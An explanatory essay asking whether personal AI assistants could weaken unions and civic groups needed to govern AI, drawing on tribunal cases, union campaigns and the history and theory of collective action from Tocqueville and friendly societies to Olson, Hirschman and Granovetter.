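# Will personal AI weaken the collective action needed to govern AI?

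## What the question asks and how the worry is argued

Personal AI is an AI assistant, companion or agent that works for one user's own ends. Examples include a chatbot that someone asks for advice about a landlord or a boss, and an app that keeps a lonely person company. Unions, mutual-aid societies, churches and civic groups have long met some of the same needs, and many used the membership they gained by doing so to check employers and governments. If people turn to AI for these needs instead, too few may remain organised to control AI and the companies that build it.

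A dismissal case from Australia shows what the change can look like for one person. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, a childcare worker, Ms Yang, went on leave around March 2024 after stress at work and incidents involving the ratio of carers to children. Her compensation claim eventually succeeded on the basis of a work-related psychological injury. In February 2025 a medical assessment found that she could not go back to that workplace, and her employer asked her to explain why it should not dismiss her. She wrote about bullying and the employer's duty to make reasonable adjustments, but said little about whether she could return at all. The employer dismissed her. She took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, with submissions she had prepared using ChatGPT, and lost. Commissioner McKinnon thought it possible that she had also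 used ChatGPT for her earlier reply to the employer, which would explain why it barely addressed her ability to return.

A worker in her position might once have taken the employer's letter to a union representative, though Mondaq's account mentions no union and she may not have had one. The representative would probably have told her to answer the employer's question. The representative would also have heard about the staffing ratios, which affected everyone who worked at the centre, and could have asked her colleagues whether they had the same complaint, whereas nothing she typed into ChatGPT reached them.

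The worry rests mainly on AI giving good advice, since people would have a good reason to keep their unions if it gave only bad advice. In 2026 Gregory Baker, a computing academic at Macquarie University, represented himself before the same tribunal and won the status of an ongoing part-time employee. Baker said trained AI agents had helped. Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case* attributes the win largely to an unusually capable user. If such wins become common, people will have less reason to call a representative.

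Collective action means people contributing to a shared goal that also benefits those who don't contribute. If three carers at a childcare centre campaign successfully for better staffing, the colleagues who kept quiet also get a lighter workload. Benefiting without contributing is called free riding, and it tempts everyone because campaigners give up time and sometimes lose their jobs. Rules on AI raise the same problem on a much larger scale, since a law that requires companies to test their systems also protects people who did nothing to support it. Social capital is the networks, trust and habits of mutual help that make joint action easier. For example, a carer who has swapped shifts with her colleagues for years already knows whom to ask for help with a campaign.

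### What governing AI requires of organised people

Passing laws is the most familiar part of governing AI. People have to want a law enough to keep asking for it while companies lobby against it, and someone has to notice when a company breaks it. In the United States, the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, backs bills such as the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act through its Tech Institute. The institute's head, Lauren McFerran, described federal progress as "baby steps" in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) and blamed the size of lobbying budgets. Technical safety work does not replace this political effort. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, that making a model safe only works if functioning institutions decide what "safe" means and hold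 developers to it.

Workers can also bargain over AI directly. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president told Axios. At Politico, unionised reporters forced management into arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools, and management dismantled the tools. Contracts, like laws, have to be enforced. Two unions at the New York Times took legal action after the company refused their requests for information on its use of AI, according to *Workers and Machines*, a newsletter from Britain's Trades Union Congress. Unions represent only 11.2% of American workers, so most workers there cannot currently bargain this way.

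Data centres need land and power, and usually some form of local permission, so residents have a say in their construction that a distant chatbot user lacks. Meta has announced a fund for communities where it builds data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. A community needs some body of its own to accept such an offer, negotiate for more or turn it down.

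Finally, people press companies from inside and outside. When Meta planned to collect data on its employees to train AI agents, staff objected, and the company let them pause the collection for up to half an hour at a time and ask for exemptions. In Britain, NHS Analysts Together, a self-organised group of health service data workers, published an open letter asking the NHS to drop its contract with the software company Palantir. The workers who build AI are especially well placed to apply such pressure, though *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) finds that researchers have paid little attention to how they might organise.

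These tasks require very different numbers of people. A few dozen engineers may get a laboratory to change a decision if it cannot easily replace them, and a roomful of residents may delay a building permit. Passing a national law usually takes support from a great many voters, or from organisations that can credibly speak for them. A general decline in membership could therefore make national laws much harder to pass while barely weakening pressure from inside the laboratories.

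### The worry in four claims

The worry is a response to a hopeful view of personal AI that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out in a 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Zuckerberg wants to deliver superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to everyone, so that "each person will become more capable of shaping the future, not less". In a passage that Platformer quotes, he adds that people and institutions with competing interests naturally check and balance one another.

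Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, replied that this leaves out what people do together. His *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) uses the term "AI individualism" for a shift from networks of people towards tailored dealings with AI. The sociologist Barry Wellman had described how the internet made people less dependent on family and neighbourhood and gave them wider networks of their own choosing. AI, Brandtzaeg argues, may reduce the need even for weak ties, the acquaintances and friends of friends who pass on information and everyday help. Help from a chatbot, unlike help from a neighbour, does not have to be returned. Over time people would have less social capital and more of what Brandtzaeg and colleagues call "AI capital", resources that privately owned systems supply on demand. The companies that supply these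 resources are also the ones that need governing, since a handful of them decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost.

Brandtzaeg writes mainly about neighbours and acquaintances, and says little about organisations with members and dues. Carried over to unions, churches and civic groups, the argument comes apart into four claims:

1. Organisations kept their members partly by meeting their needs.
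2. Personal AI meets those needs for each person separately.
3. People therefore join less, or leave.
4. The loss weakens control over AI.

If the first claim is right, the historical record should show that membership grew where organisations offered insurance, advice or company, and shrank where people could get the same things elsewhere. The economist Mancur Olson gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, arguing that large groups rarely act together unless members get something that outsiders do not. But the claim is only that people join partly for such benefits. They also join out of conviction, or because everyone on their shift has joined. The more these other motives explain membership, the less AI can reduce it.

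Whether the second claim holds depends on the need. A chatbot can provide advice at any hour and some company, but it cannot pay a striker's rent. It can offer partial protection. A personal agent, meaning personal AI that acts for its user by negotiating, buying or filing documents, can send the employer a well-argued complaint, but it can threaten to withdraw only its user's labour, whereas a union can threaten to withdraw all its members' labour.

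The difficulty with the third claim is the word "therefore". Substitution means that another supplier now meets a need that an organisation used to meet for its members, and using AI is not proof that this has happened. The TUC reports that union representatives in Britain now receive large volumes of AI-assisted casework from their own members, so those members are using chatbots while staying in their union. Timing matters too, because the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) describes a move from collective matters to individual disputes that goes back ten years, well before ChatGPT existed, although it has sped up in the last three. A fair test would follow the same people over time, or compare similar people who do and do not use AI for these needs, and see who joins and who leaves.

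An example with invented figures shows how the claims combine. Suppose that 30 of every 100 members joined mainly for advice, that AI advises half of those 30 well enough, and that a third of that half then leave. The organisation loses five of every 100 members, which might have little effect. But some joint efforts need a minimum number of people or amount of money to start, which the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver called a critical mass. A group already close to that minimum could become unable to act after losing 5% of its members.

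The fourth claim concerns results, meaning laws, contract terms, building permits and company decisions. The test is whether these depend more on how many people are organised or on things such as expert regulators, court cases and a few well-placed employees. The causation may also run the other way. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) treats disrupted social ties as a possible effect of concentrated AI power. If that is right, weak organisations would be partly a result of the companies' power as well as a cause of it.

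### Three rival accounts

In a draft paper, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offer a rival to the substitution argument: AI erodes people's leverage, meaning the harm they can do to the powerful by refusing to cooperate. Samsung Electronics' chip workers in South Korea used their leverage in 2026, when they threatened a strike that stood to disrupt the world's chip supply and take half a percentage point off the country's growth. They won 10.5% of the company's operating profits. The paper's argument is that institutions answer to citizens largely because they need them for taxes, labour, military service and legitimacy. Governments that live off oil instead of broad taxation tend to be less accountable, and AI could have a similar effect by letting institutions do without people's work. In the past, people who had lost power in one area could push back from another. When the rich captured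 politics, for example, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that AI weakens people's economic, ideological, military and political power at the same time, leaving them no area to push back from. On this account, people may be as willing to organise as ever, and may do so, but still lose.

A more hopeful account is that AI could make organising easier, since much of a union's work is slow and done by hand. The TUC's *Augmenting union education with AI* says that union building "never gets anywhere without lots and lots of one-on-one conversations", and the TUC has worked with PCS, a civil service union, on whether AI could help representatives prepare for them. Machine translation might let a representative talk to a new group of migrant workers, according to the TUC's *How are unions using AI?*. Outside unions, *Puppets or partners?* (2026)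 considers networks in which real people spread messages that AI helps to write. It grants that such a network could be a "force multiplier" for scattered local activists who oppose a company's plans, and could help people who hold a view but lack the skill to argue it. Much depends on who runs the hub that coordinates the messages, and the paper warns that incumbents may gain most.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a further problem. Officials have long treated a well-argued submission as a rough sign that somebody cared enough to write it. Once AI can write one for anybody, a submission is weaker evidence of how much the sender cares, even if every sender is a real person with a real opinion. Participation could then increase greatly with little effect on results.

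The last rival view is that AI will give people shared grievances, and anger has brought new members into movements before. In a statement published by IPPR, a British think tank, TUC general secretary Paul Nowak drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which he said brought fifty years of stagnant wages, and it took the birth of the labour movement to shift the gains towards workers. Technology workers are the obvious group to watch today. Unions represent only 4.4% of Americans in computer occupations, and Tim Newman of TechEquity, an advocacy group, told Axios that high pay and perks had given such workers an "illusion of protection", which layoffs are now breaking.

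Workers with a reason to organise can lose leverage when their employer tells them it can manage without them. The TUC describes how TikTok announced more than 400 redundancies among its content moderators in London, citing AI and offshoring, a week before the workers were due to vote on forming a union.

The four accounts predict different things about who joins, who takes part and who gets their way.

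| Account | Membership | Participation | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution (the worry) | Falls, soonest where advice or company was the main attraction | Falls along with membership | Get worse because fewer people push |
| Lost leverage | May hold or grow | May hold or grow | Get worse even when many people push |
| Cheaper organising | Holds or grows, especially in small and new groups | Rises | Improve, unless officials discount AI-written appeals or incumbents gain more |
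| Grievance | Grows where AI threatens jobs or neighbourhoods | Rises in bursts, after layoffs or building plans | Improve where the people affected still have leverage |

Substitution and lost leverage would both lead to poor results, so poor results alone can't show which is happening. Membership figures could, at least in principle, because if unions and civic groups keep their members and still lose, substitution is the wrong explanation. Falling membership is weaker evidence for substitution than it looks, since it began in many places long before chatbots and has other causes. Several of the accounts could also be true at once, of different people or even of the same person, who might ask a chatbot about a payslip and a few months later join a picket over AI layoffs. Grievance is likely to be visible first, since a walkout makes the news on the day it happens. When people don't join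 a union because they can ask a chatbot instead, there is no event to report, and it may take years of membership figures to detect the change.

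## 1830s to 1930s: organisations built on members' needs

The idea that people lose power when they stop joining organisations is much older than AI. Alexis de Tocqueville gave an influential early version in *Democracy in America*, whose second volume appeared in 1840. Tocqueville, a French magistrate who had toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, wanted to know how people could stay free once they no longer lived under lords.

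Tocqueville used "individualism", then a new word, for something milder than selfishness: a "mature and calm feeling" that leads people to withdraw into a small circle of family and friends and leave the rest of society to itself. He thought that people with enough money and education to look after themselves come to believe they owe nobody anything and need nobody's help. He blamed this more on bad judgement than on bad character.

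It was bad judgement because equals are weak on their own. A great lord could carry out a large project by ordering his dependants to help. Equals cannot give one another such orders, so Tocqueville thought they could do almost nothing unless they learned to help one another voluntarily. Each of them also contributes very little, so an association needs a great many members before it has any power. Equality therefore makes associations both more necessary and harder to form.

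One of Tocqueville's examples is a temperance campaign. When he heard that a hundred thousand Americans had publicly promised to give up spirits, he was amused and wondered why they didn't just drink water at home. He later decided that by acting together they had made sobriety respectable, just as a great lord might make plain clothes respectable by wearing them. In France, he thought, each of the hundred thousand would have written separately to the government.

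Tocqueville saw combining with others as a skill, and called it the "mother science" because progress in all the others depended on it. People learned it on small, local matters. A landowner with no interest in the affairs of the state will notice a proposal for a road across the end of his estate, and soon find he needs his neighbours' support. Lin and Ganz, in *AI and Practicing Democracy*, quote the remark in another translation, as "knowledge of how to combine", and apply it to organising today. In their view, a union that wins a contract has also given its members practice in using power together.

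Tocqueville feared a government that would make all this unnecessary. He imagined an "immense and tutelary power", mild and careful, that would provide for people's security, supply their needs and manage their main concerns, while each person lived apart as a stranger to the rest. They might even elect it. As it did more for them, they would lose the habit of associating and so need it more. Brandtzaeg's argument about AI is similar, with companies in the government's place, though people can change their chatbot more easily than their government.

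Tocqueville thought that even isolated people had some recourse, because a free press let the weakest person appeal to the whole nation and courts had to hear complaints from even the humblest. He had no membership figures, and many of the associations he admired built churches or distributed books and paid their members nothing. His account explains why associations mattered, but it is weak evidence that people joined them to meet their own needs. The insurance clubs that spread in the following decades are a better test of that.

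### How friendly societies and lodges worked

Friendly societies in Britain and fraternal orders in the United States were clubs whose members insured one another. In *The Friendly Planet*, a history of these clubs across the English-speaking world, Downing (2015) attributes their popularity to the risk that a wage earner's household would lose its income overnight if he fell ill or died. Most households had neither a welfare state nor a commercial insurer to turn to.

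A member paid dues into his local branch, or lodge, every month or quarter. When he was ill, the branch paid him sick money and helped him see a doctor, and when he died, it paid his family a lump sum. American orders generally concentrated on death benefits and British societies on sickness. Branches made no profit, largely ran their own affairs, elected their officers and held ceremonies. Many American lodges contracted with a doctor to treat their members. Medical societies hated the practice, and by the 1910s they were punishing doctors who accepted such contracts.

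The insurance was often financially unsound. Many early societies charged young and old the same and paid each year's claims out of that year's dues, so they depended on a supply of young recruits. But members tended to recruit people their own age, so the members of a branch grew old together. Sick pay also gave people a reason to stay at home longer than they needed to. Downing tested for this with New Zealand records from the 1870s and 1880s and found that members did not claim more where benefits were higher, but did claim more in larger branches, perhaps because it was harder to keep an eye on everyone or because members felt less obligation to people they hardly knew.

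Many people belonged to these organisations. Britain had 6 million friendly society members in 1904, and about 22% of adult men in New Zealand belonged in 1914. Beito (2000), in *From Mutual Aid to Welfare State*, estimates that a third of adult American men were in lodges in 1910, and calls this conservative. Shepherd (2024), in *Reciprocal Aid*, notes that this estimate leaves out women and children in the orders' auxiliary bodies. The essay *Charity and Friendly Societies* puts combined American membership that year at 13 million or more, but this counts some people more than once because many belonged to several societies. Insurance was a large part of their business. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *More than Funny Hats and Little Cars*, some 8.5 million Americans held life insurance through a fraternal society by 1910, more than held it through commercial companies.

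Most orders restricted who could join. Of the five American societies that Beito describes, two were all Black and three all white. Among the white orders, the Loyal Order of Moose admitted only men and the Ladies of the Maccabees only women. A leader of the Maccabees argued that women in mixed organisations became timid and gave up their rights to the men. Separate orders gave excluded people organisations of their own, but Black and white labourers who both feared a pauper's funeral paid into different funds and rarely met as fellow members.

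Many members also took little part in their societies. From the middle of the nineteenth century, English lodges grew much larger and met less often. Downing finds that attendance was persistently low and a small clique did most of the recruiting. Australian and New Zealand branches were smaller and livelier. For many British members, the society was probably something like an insurance policy with rituals, and they learned little of the skill Tocqueville described by paying for it.

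### From dues to strike funds, officers and votes

To pay sick benefits, a society had to collect small sums from people with little to spare, keep accounts, settle disputed claims and elect people to do this work. It could then use the same organisation for other purposes.

Unions show this most directly, since many offered the same benefits. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, formed in Britain in 1851, charged skilled men a shilling a week and paid sick, funeral and unemployment money as well as strike pay. A man who left lost benefits he might have been paying towards for years, so he had a reason to stay when there was no dispute, and the union had money ready when one came. It could also help other trades, and gave £3,000 to London building workers during their 1859 dispute. But a long strike used up money that older members were counting on, so officers had a reason to avoid one.

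The Independent Order of Saint Luke, a Black fraternal order based in Richmond, Virginia, went further into politics than most. Former slaves founded it after the Civil War, and it first offered sickness and burial insurance. Maggie Walker, who led it from 1899 to 1934, urged members to save part of every dollar. In 1903 the order opened a savings bank, and Walker became the first Black woman in American history to be a bank president. The order also set up a printing plant, a newspaper and, for a short time, a department store where Black women could shop without insults from white merchants.

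By then the order had members, money, experienced leaders and a way to reach people without going through white editors. In 1904 Walker and the United Order of True Reformers, another Black society, protested together against a streetcar segregation law. She later campaigned for women's votes to count. By the 1920s about 80% of Richmond's eligible Black voters were women, which Beito credits partly to her.

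Changing the law was much harder. Virginia made segregation on streetcars compulsory in 1906. Its voting rules kept most Black citizens from the polls, so even an organisation this capable could not win against a government that didn't need its members' votes.

Most orders officially tried to stay out of politics. The Ladies of the Maccabees had a rule against it, though many of their leaders were prominent in the campaigns for women's suffrage and temperance. Lodges taught members how to run a meeting and handle money, and some members used those skills elsewhere. Lodges seem less useful as a check on employers, because workers would have found it awkward to plan a strike in a group that included their employer. The True Reformers boasted of making "capital and labor friends", and the Moose advertised that a working man might preside over a meeting while his employer sat listening. Beito,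 who wrote his account for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, admires this mixing of classes.

### Leverage and the vote

Another explanation of the period's reforms emphasises ordinary people's leverage more than their clubs. Factories brought many workers together in towns, where they could plan strikes and halt production. Governments came to depend on ordinary people to pay taxes and fight wars. In 1912 the Italian prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, extended the vote while sending conscripts to conquer Libya. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* cites this as a case of war leading a government to share power. The fear that AI will remove people's leverage assumes that this dependence was a major cause of the reforms.

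In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) present a formal theory of how the threat of revolt led rich elites to give the vote to poor people who would then tax them. They argue that elites could not always keep power by offering the poor money instead, because the poor would not always have believed the offer.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose redistribution is worth 1 unit a year to a poor person, and each year counts for nine tenths as much as the year before. Permanent redistribution is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 units, of which 9 lie in the future. An elite that stays in power will redistribute only in years when the poor can revolt. If the poor can revolt now, and have a chance *q* of being able to in any later year, the most the elite can credibly offer is worth 1 + 9*q*.

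Suppose a revolution would be worth 6 units to each poor person, after subtracting what it destroys. If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, the elite's offer is worth 1.9 to them, so they will reject it. The elite then has to give them the vote, which is worth the full 10 because a poor majority can set taxes every year. If the poor can threaten revolution in nine years out of ten, the offer is worth 9.1, and the elite can keep its power by paying.

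People who are always ready to revolt may get money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, with the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century while its parliament still could not appoint ministers. In Britain, socialist parties were weak and unions "of little importance", but Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Before the 1867 reform, campaigners founded the National Reform Union and the Reform League, and crowds rioted in Hyde Park. The electorate then grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

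This theory does not explain how organisers got people onto the streets. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that anyone who sits out a revolution can expect no share of the gains, so nobody is tempted to free ride. In practice, a rioter risked prison or death for a vote that a neighbour who stayed at home would also receive.

Several historical studies test whether the threat of unrest led to reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots, a wave of rural unrest in 1830 and 1831, within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Reformers did better in the 1831 election where there had been more riots nearby. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied how members of parliament voted on reform in March 1831. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role,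 urban violence had some influence, and rural violence had none. Nearby riots may have frightened voters into supporting reform, while their representatives paid more attention to petitions and crowds in the towns.

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) read the 1832 Act quite differently in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, arguing that the reforming Whigs mainly wanted to stop the Crown and its allies from controlling parliament. Property owners had long refused to pay for professional police because they feared that a king would use them, and were more willing once their own representatives controlled spending. The Act gave the vote in towns to men whose property was worth at least £10 a year in rent. It took the vote away from many poor men who lived outside the boroughs where they voted, and electorates shrank in a third of the boroughs that survived. Police forces followed within a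 few years. In 81 boroughs that set one up in 1836, the police accounted for 23% of the borough's spending the next year, on average.

Leverage still matters in this version, but it belonged to people with taxable property. The rioters got a police force.

*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) offers the broadest challenge, covering every move to democracy since 1800. Theories in which rulers deliberately share power, whether to avoid revolution or for another reason, fit at most about a third of the cases. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and made mistakes that weakened them. The threat of revolt is therefore a much less general cause than Acemoglu and Robinson's four main countries suggest. Organisation can still matter, because a ruler's mistake is most useful to people who are ready to act on it.

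### How much shared need explains

People who ran the lodges believed that benefits brought members in. In 1915, as American states began to provide for workers, the magazine of the Fraternal Order of Eagles warned that "no fraternity can depend entirely on its recreational features to attract members". The order's officers were well placed to know why people joined, but historians still argue about whether they were right about what would happen when the state took over.

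Need alone can't explain membership, because far more people were in need than joined. According to the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, 40% of New York families earning under $1,000 a year in 1909 had someone in a mutual-aid society, but ethnicity predicted membership better than income did. German, Bohemian and Russian immigrants joined at about twice the rate of native-born whites and six times the rate of the Irish. The institute suggests that newcomers may have needed more protection. A shared language and religion probably also made it easier for members to trust each other with their money.

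Religion itself was part of the attraction. New members of the Order of Saint Luke promised to be true to the Christian faith, and the ritual made them brothers and sisters of one family. A hundred thousand people took the temperance pledge that amused Tocqueville, although it offered no sick pay.

Law and repression determined which organisations could exist. French workers needed protection long before the 1860s, when their government legalised strikes and began to tolerate unions. In Britain, a state registrar helped friendly societies put their finances in order. Downing thinks this is one reason they outlasted many American orders, which spent years fighting over what the law should require. Segregation gave Black Americans needs that white Americans did not have, and a reason to meet them through their own organisations.

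Members' needs explain why people paid their dues better than they explain what the organisations did with the money. The Moose and the Order of Saint Luke both offered sickness and burial benefits. The Moose signed up politicians from both parties and built an orphanage in Illinois, while Saint Luke used its resources to oppose lynching and segregation. If cheaper burial insurance had become available in 1904, both might have lost members, but only Saint Luke's losses would have weakened a protest.

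## 1965 to 1990: theories of why people join, leave or stay out

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group will not necessarily act together on a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, because each person does better by letting the others contribute. Until the 1960s most social scientists had assumed that people with a shared interest would act on it together. They expected workers who wanted higher wages to form a union, and farmers who wanted higher prices to form a lobby.

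Olson took the argument from markets. Wheat farmers might all earn more if they all grew less, because the price would rise. But a farmer who cuts only his own crop has no noticeable effect on the price and has less wheat to sell. He has the same reason not to pay for a lobby that asks the government to keep the price up. Olson doubted that loyalty, which people feel to a group but not to a market, would be enough to make them contribute. Few loyalties are stronger than patriotism, he argued, and everyone benefits from courts and police, yet no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

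The problem gets worse as a group grows. Each person receives a smaller share of whatever her effort achieves, and organising everybody costs more. A few large firms may pay for a lobby without any inducement because each gains enough to make it worthwhile. Olson called large groups "latent" because they can use their power only if something makes their members contribute. He thought this had to be a selective incentive, meaning a benefit that only those who join or contribute receive, or a penalty that only they avoid.

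### The decision to join

A short inequality sums up the choice facing a worker who thinks only of her own gain. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published a similar one about voting in 1968. She joins the union if

*pV* + *S* − *c* > 0

Here *V* is the value to her of the shared gain, such as a better contract, and *p* is the effect of her own membership on the union's chance of winning it. *S* is how much more the members-only benefits are worth than the best alternative outside the union. *c* is the burden of membership to her, in money, time and risk.

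In a hypothetical workplace of 10,000 people, a better contract would be worth $2,000 to each worker, and each new union member adds one ten-thousandth to the chance of winning it. A worker's expected gain from joining, *pV*, is therefore 20 cents. Membership costs $400, so without a selective incentive she stays out. Yet her joining would also be worth 20 cents to each of her colleagues, which brings the gain for the whole workforce to $2,000, five times what membership would cost her. If everyone reasons as she does, they all miss a contract worth $20 million in total.

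Now suppose the union gives its members advice and representation worth $450 more to her than anything she could get elsewhere. The sum is $0.20 + $450 − $400, or $50.20, so she joins.

Then she starts using a good AI adviser. The union's help is as good as before, but its advantage over the alternative has shrunk, so *S* falls to $300. The sum is now −$99.80, and she leaves. But AI might also make it easier to take part, for example by translating documents, arranging meetings around shifts and doing paperwork. If that cuts *c* to $280, the sum is $20.20 and she joins again. Whether AI leads her to leave or join therefore depends on how far *S* and *c* each fall, which we can learn only from evidence, not from theory alone.

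Her effect on the contract hardly changes this result. Even if AI made each member ten times as useful to the campaign, *pV* would be only $2. A small group, though, can lose much of its private appeal and survive. In a workplace of ten people, *p* might be one tenth and *pV* $200. With *S* at $300 and *c* still at $400, she would be $100 better off staying.

### Lobbying as a by-product

If Olson was right, large lobbies must attract their members with something other than lobbying. One of his main examples was the American Medical Association, which offered its members help defending against malpractice suits, technical conferences and a journal. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received the journal. Drug companies' advertisements brought in much of the association's revenue, and it could then spend millions of dollars fighting compulsory health insurance. Olson called this political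 power a by-product of the services. Doctors had reason to keep paying even if they disliked the politics, so such a lobby can be powerful without representing its members' views.

The services have to be worth more to members than they cost to provide, by enough to pay for the politics. Olson put this condition in a footnote, but it matters a good deal for AI. Suppose the worker's $400 is all dues, and the union spends $250 of it on advice and $150 on bargaining and lobbying. If AI reduces *S* to $300, the union can keep her by cutting its dues to $300. Membership would hold steady, but the union would have only $50 per member for bargaining and lobbying, a third of what it had before. If AI also reduced the union's cost of giving advice to $130, it could charge $280 and still have its $150.

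Some early unions did rely on services. American railway unions offered accident insurance to men many commercial insurers would not cover, and for a time the conductors' union did almost nothing else. When some of the insurance schemes lost money, the unions fell back on seniority rights, which their contracts guaranteed only to members. Unions also took up members' complaints against foremen, and a worker who did not join could expect the union to deal with his complaint last.

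By 1965, Olson thought, these attractions had weakened because workers could get similar benefits without joining a union. Social security and private insurers offered similar protection, and American law required unions to represent non-members fairly. But Olson did not think this threatened most unions, because they relied on compulsion. About 95% of unionised American workers came under arrangements that made it difficult to avoid belonging or paying.

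Compulsion to join or pay a union is weaker today. In 1990 Britain made it unlawful to refuse someone a job for not belonging to a union, and in 2018 the US Supreme Court ended compulsory union fees for public employees. Where workers are free to leave, services matter more than Olson supposed, and another supplier may draw members away, as an independent unemployment fund did in Finland. Olson also warned that his theory was not much use for studying religious and charitable bodies, so it fits a union's advice service much better than a congregation.

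Oliver and Marwell, in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), describe another puzzle about selective incentives. Somebody has to pay for them, and everyone would prefer that somebody else did, so setting up an incentive such as an advice service is itself a collective action. Olson addressed this problem for compulsory membership by arguing that unions began as small local groups, which could form without compulsion and impose it later.

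### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman, another economist, distinguished two ways people respond when they are unhappy with an organisation they use or belong to. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things, which he called voice. Economists tended to trust exit, since a firm that loses customers has a reason to improve.

Hirschman had seen exit fail in Nigeria, where the railways gave poor service even though lorries competed with them. The customers who switched to lorries were the ones who cared most about good service and were most likely to have complained effectively. Public money protected the railways from the loss of revenue. He saw a similar danger in state schools. If the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools, state schools lose the people who would have fought hardest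 to improve them.

The same could happen to a union branch. Suppose 100 people belong, and five of them read the contracts, speak at meetings and challenge the officers. If those five are also the best at using AI, they may be the first to find that they can manage alone. If they left, the branch would lose only 5% of its members but nearly all its capacity to argue with the employer or correct its own mistakes. The Australian academic who won his tribunal case with AI agents had the kind of ability that a branch would badly miss.

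However, the most capable members may have little reason to leave. People who run a branch usually give more advice than they receive, so *S* is probably not why they stay. AI might be most useful to members who struggle with forms, and if they left, the union would lose their dues but few of the people who speak up at meetings. Hirschman also considered loyalty important, because attachment to an organisation can keep people in it long enough to try to put it right.

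People can also stay but stop using their voice. For example, a carer might keep paying her dues but take every complaint about staffing to a chatbot.

Being able to leave can also make complaints more effective, since officers have more reason to listen to a member they might lose. In 1989 thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary while others demonstrated at home. Hirschman had expected emigration to weaken protest, but later concluded that in this case the two had strengthened each other. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, also found that theory does not settle whether customers complain more or less when they have more suppliers to choose from. Their data on local telephone service gave Hirschman's conjecture considerable support. But unlike a customer who changes telephone company, a worker who leaves her union may upset her colleagues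 and have to explain her decision to them.

### Thresholds

The risk of going on strike depends on how many others do it. An employer can dismiss one striker much more easily than a thousand. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled this kind of choice. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group that she must see acting before she acts herself. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

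His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Newspapers would probably describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

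The size of the riot depends on who changes. If the person with a threshold of 60 had become slightly more cautious instead, the riot would have stopped at 60 people. If the person with a threshold of 99 had gone home, the other 99 would have rioted anyway. A union could therefore still hold a large strike after losing many reluctant members, but the loss of one person who usually walks out early could prevent the strike.

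Granovetter found a similar effect with a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, keeping the average at 25 while he changed how much they varied. When people's thresholds were close together, hardly anyone rioted. As he let them vary more, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six of the 100. Once the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. A survey could therefore show that workers are on average as willing to strike as they were ten years ago, and miss a change in how much they differ that makes strikes collapse or spread.

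Friendships can also change the result. A woman who will join once half the crowd has joined stays out if 48 out of 100 people have. But if she knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those friends have joined, and each friend influences her as much as two strangers, she reacts as though 63 out of 120 people had joined, or 52.5%, and she joins.

Friendships can hinder collective action as well as help it. In Granovetter's model, a friend's choice counts twice as much as a stranger's, whether the friend joins or holds back. When he added friendships to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in most of his simulations was a single rioter. If AI leaves people with fewer friends at work, strikes could become rarer or more frequent, depending on who knows whom and who is willing to go first.

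### Critical mass

Granovetter's model includes how rioters respond to one another but not what their action achieves, which Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) added in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*. Their critical mass is a small part of the population that makes large contributions while most people do little or nothing. Sometimes this group provides the whole benefit for everyone else. In other cases it makes the contributions needed to get started, after which many more people find it worth joining.

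Suppose closing a neighbourhood's school would lower the value of its 1,000 homes by $20,000 each, or $20 million in all, and a lawyer could certainly save the school for $100,000. No ordinary homeowner would pay $100,000 to save $20,000. But a developer about to sell 50 of the homes would lose $1 million if the school closed, so he would be $900,000 better off paying the lawyer himself. The average resident's interest is therefore a poor predictor of whether anyone will act.

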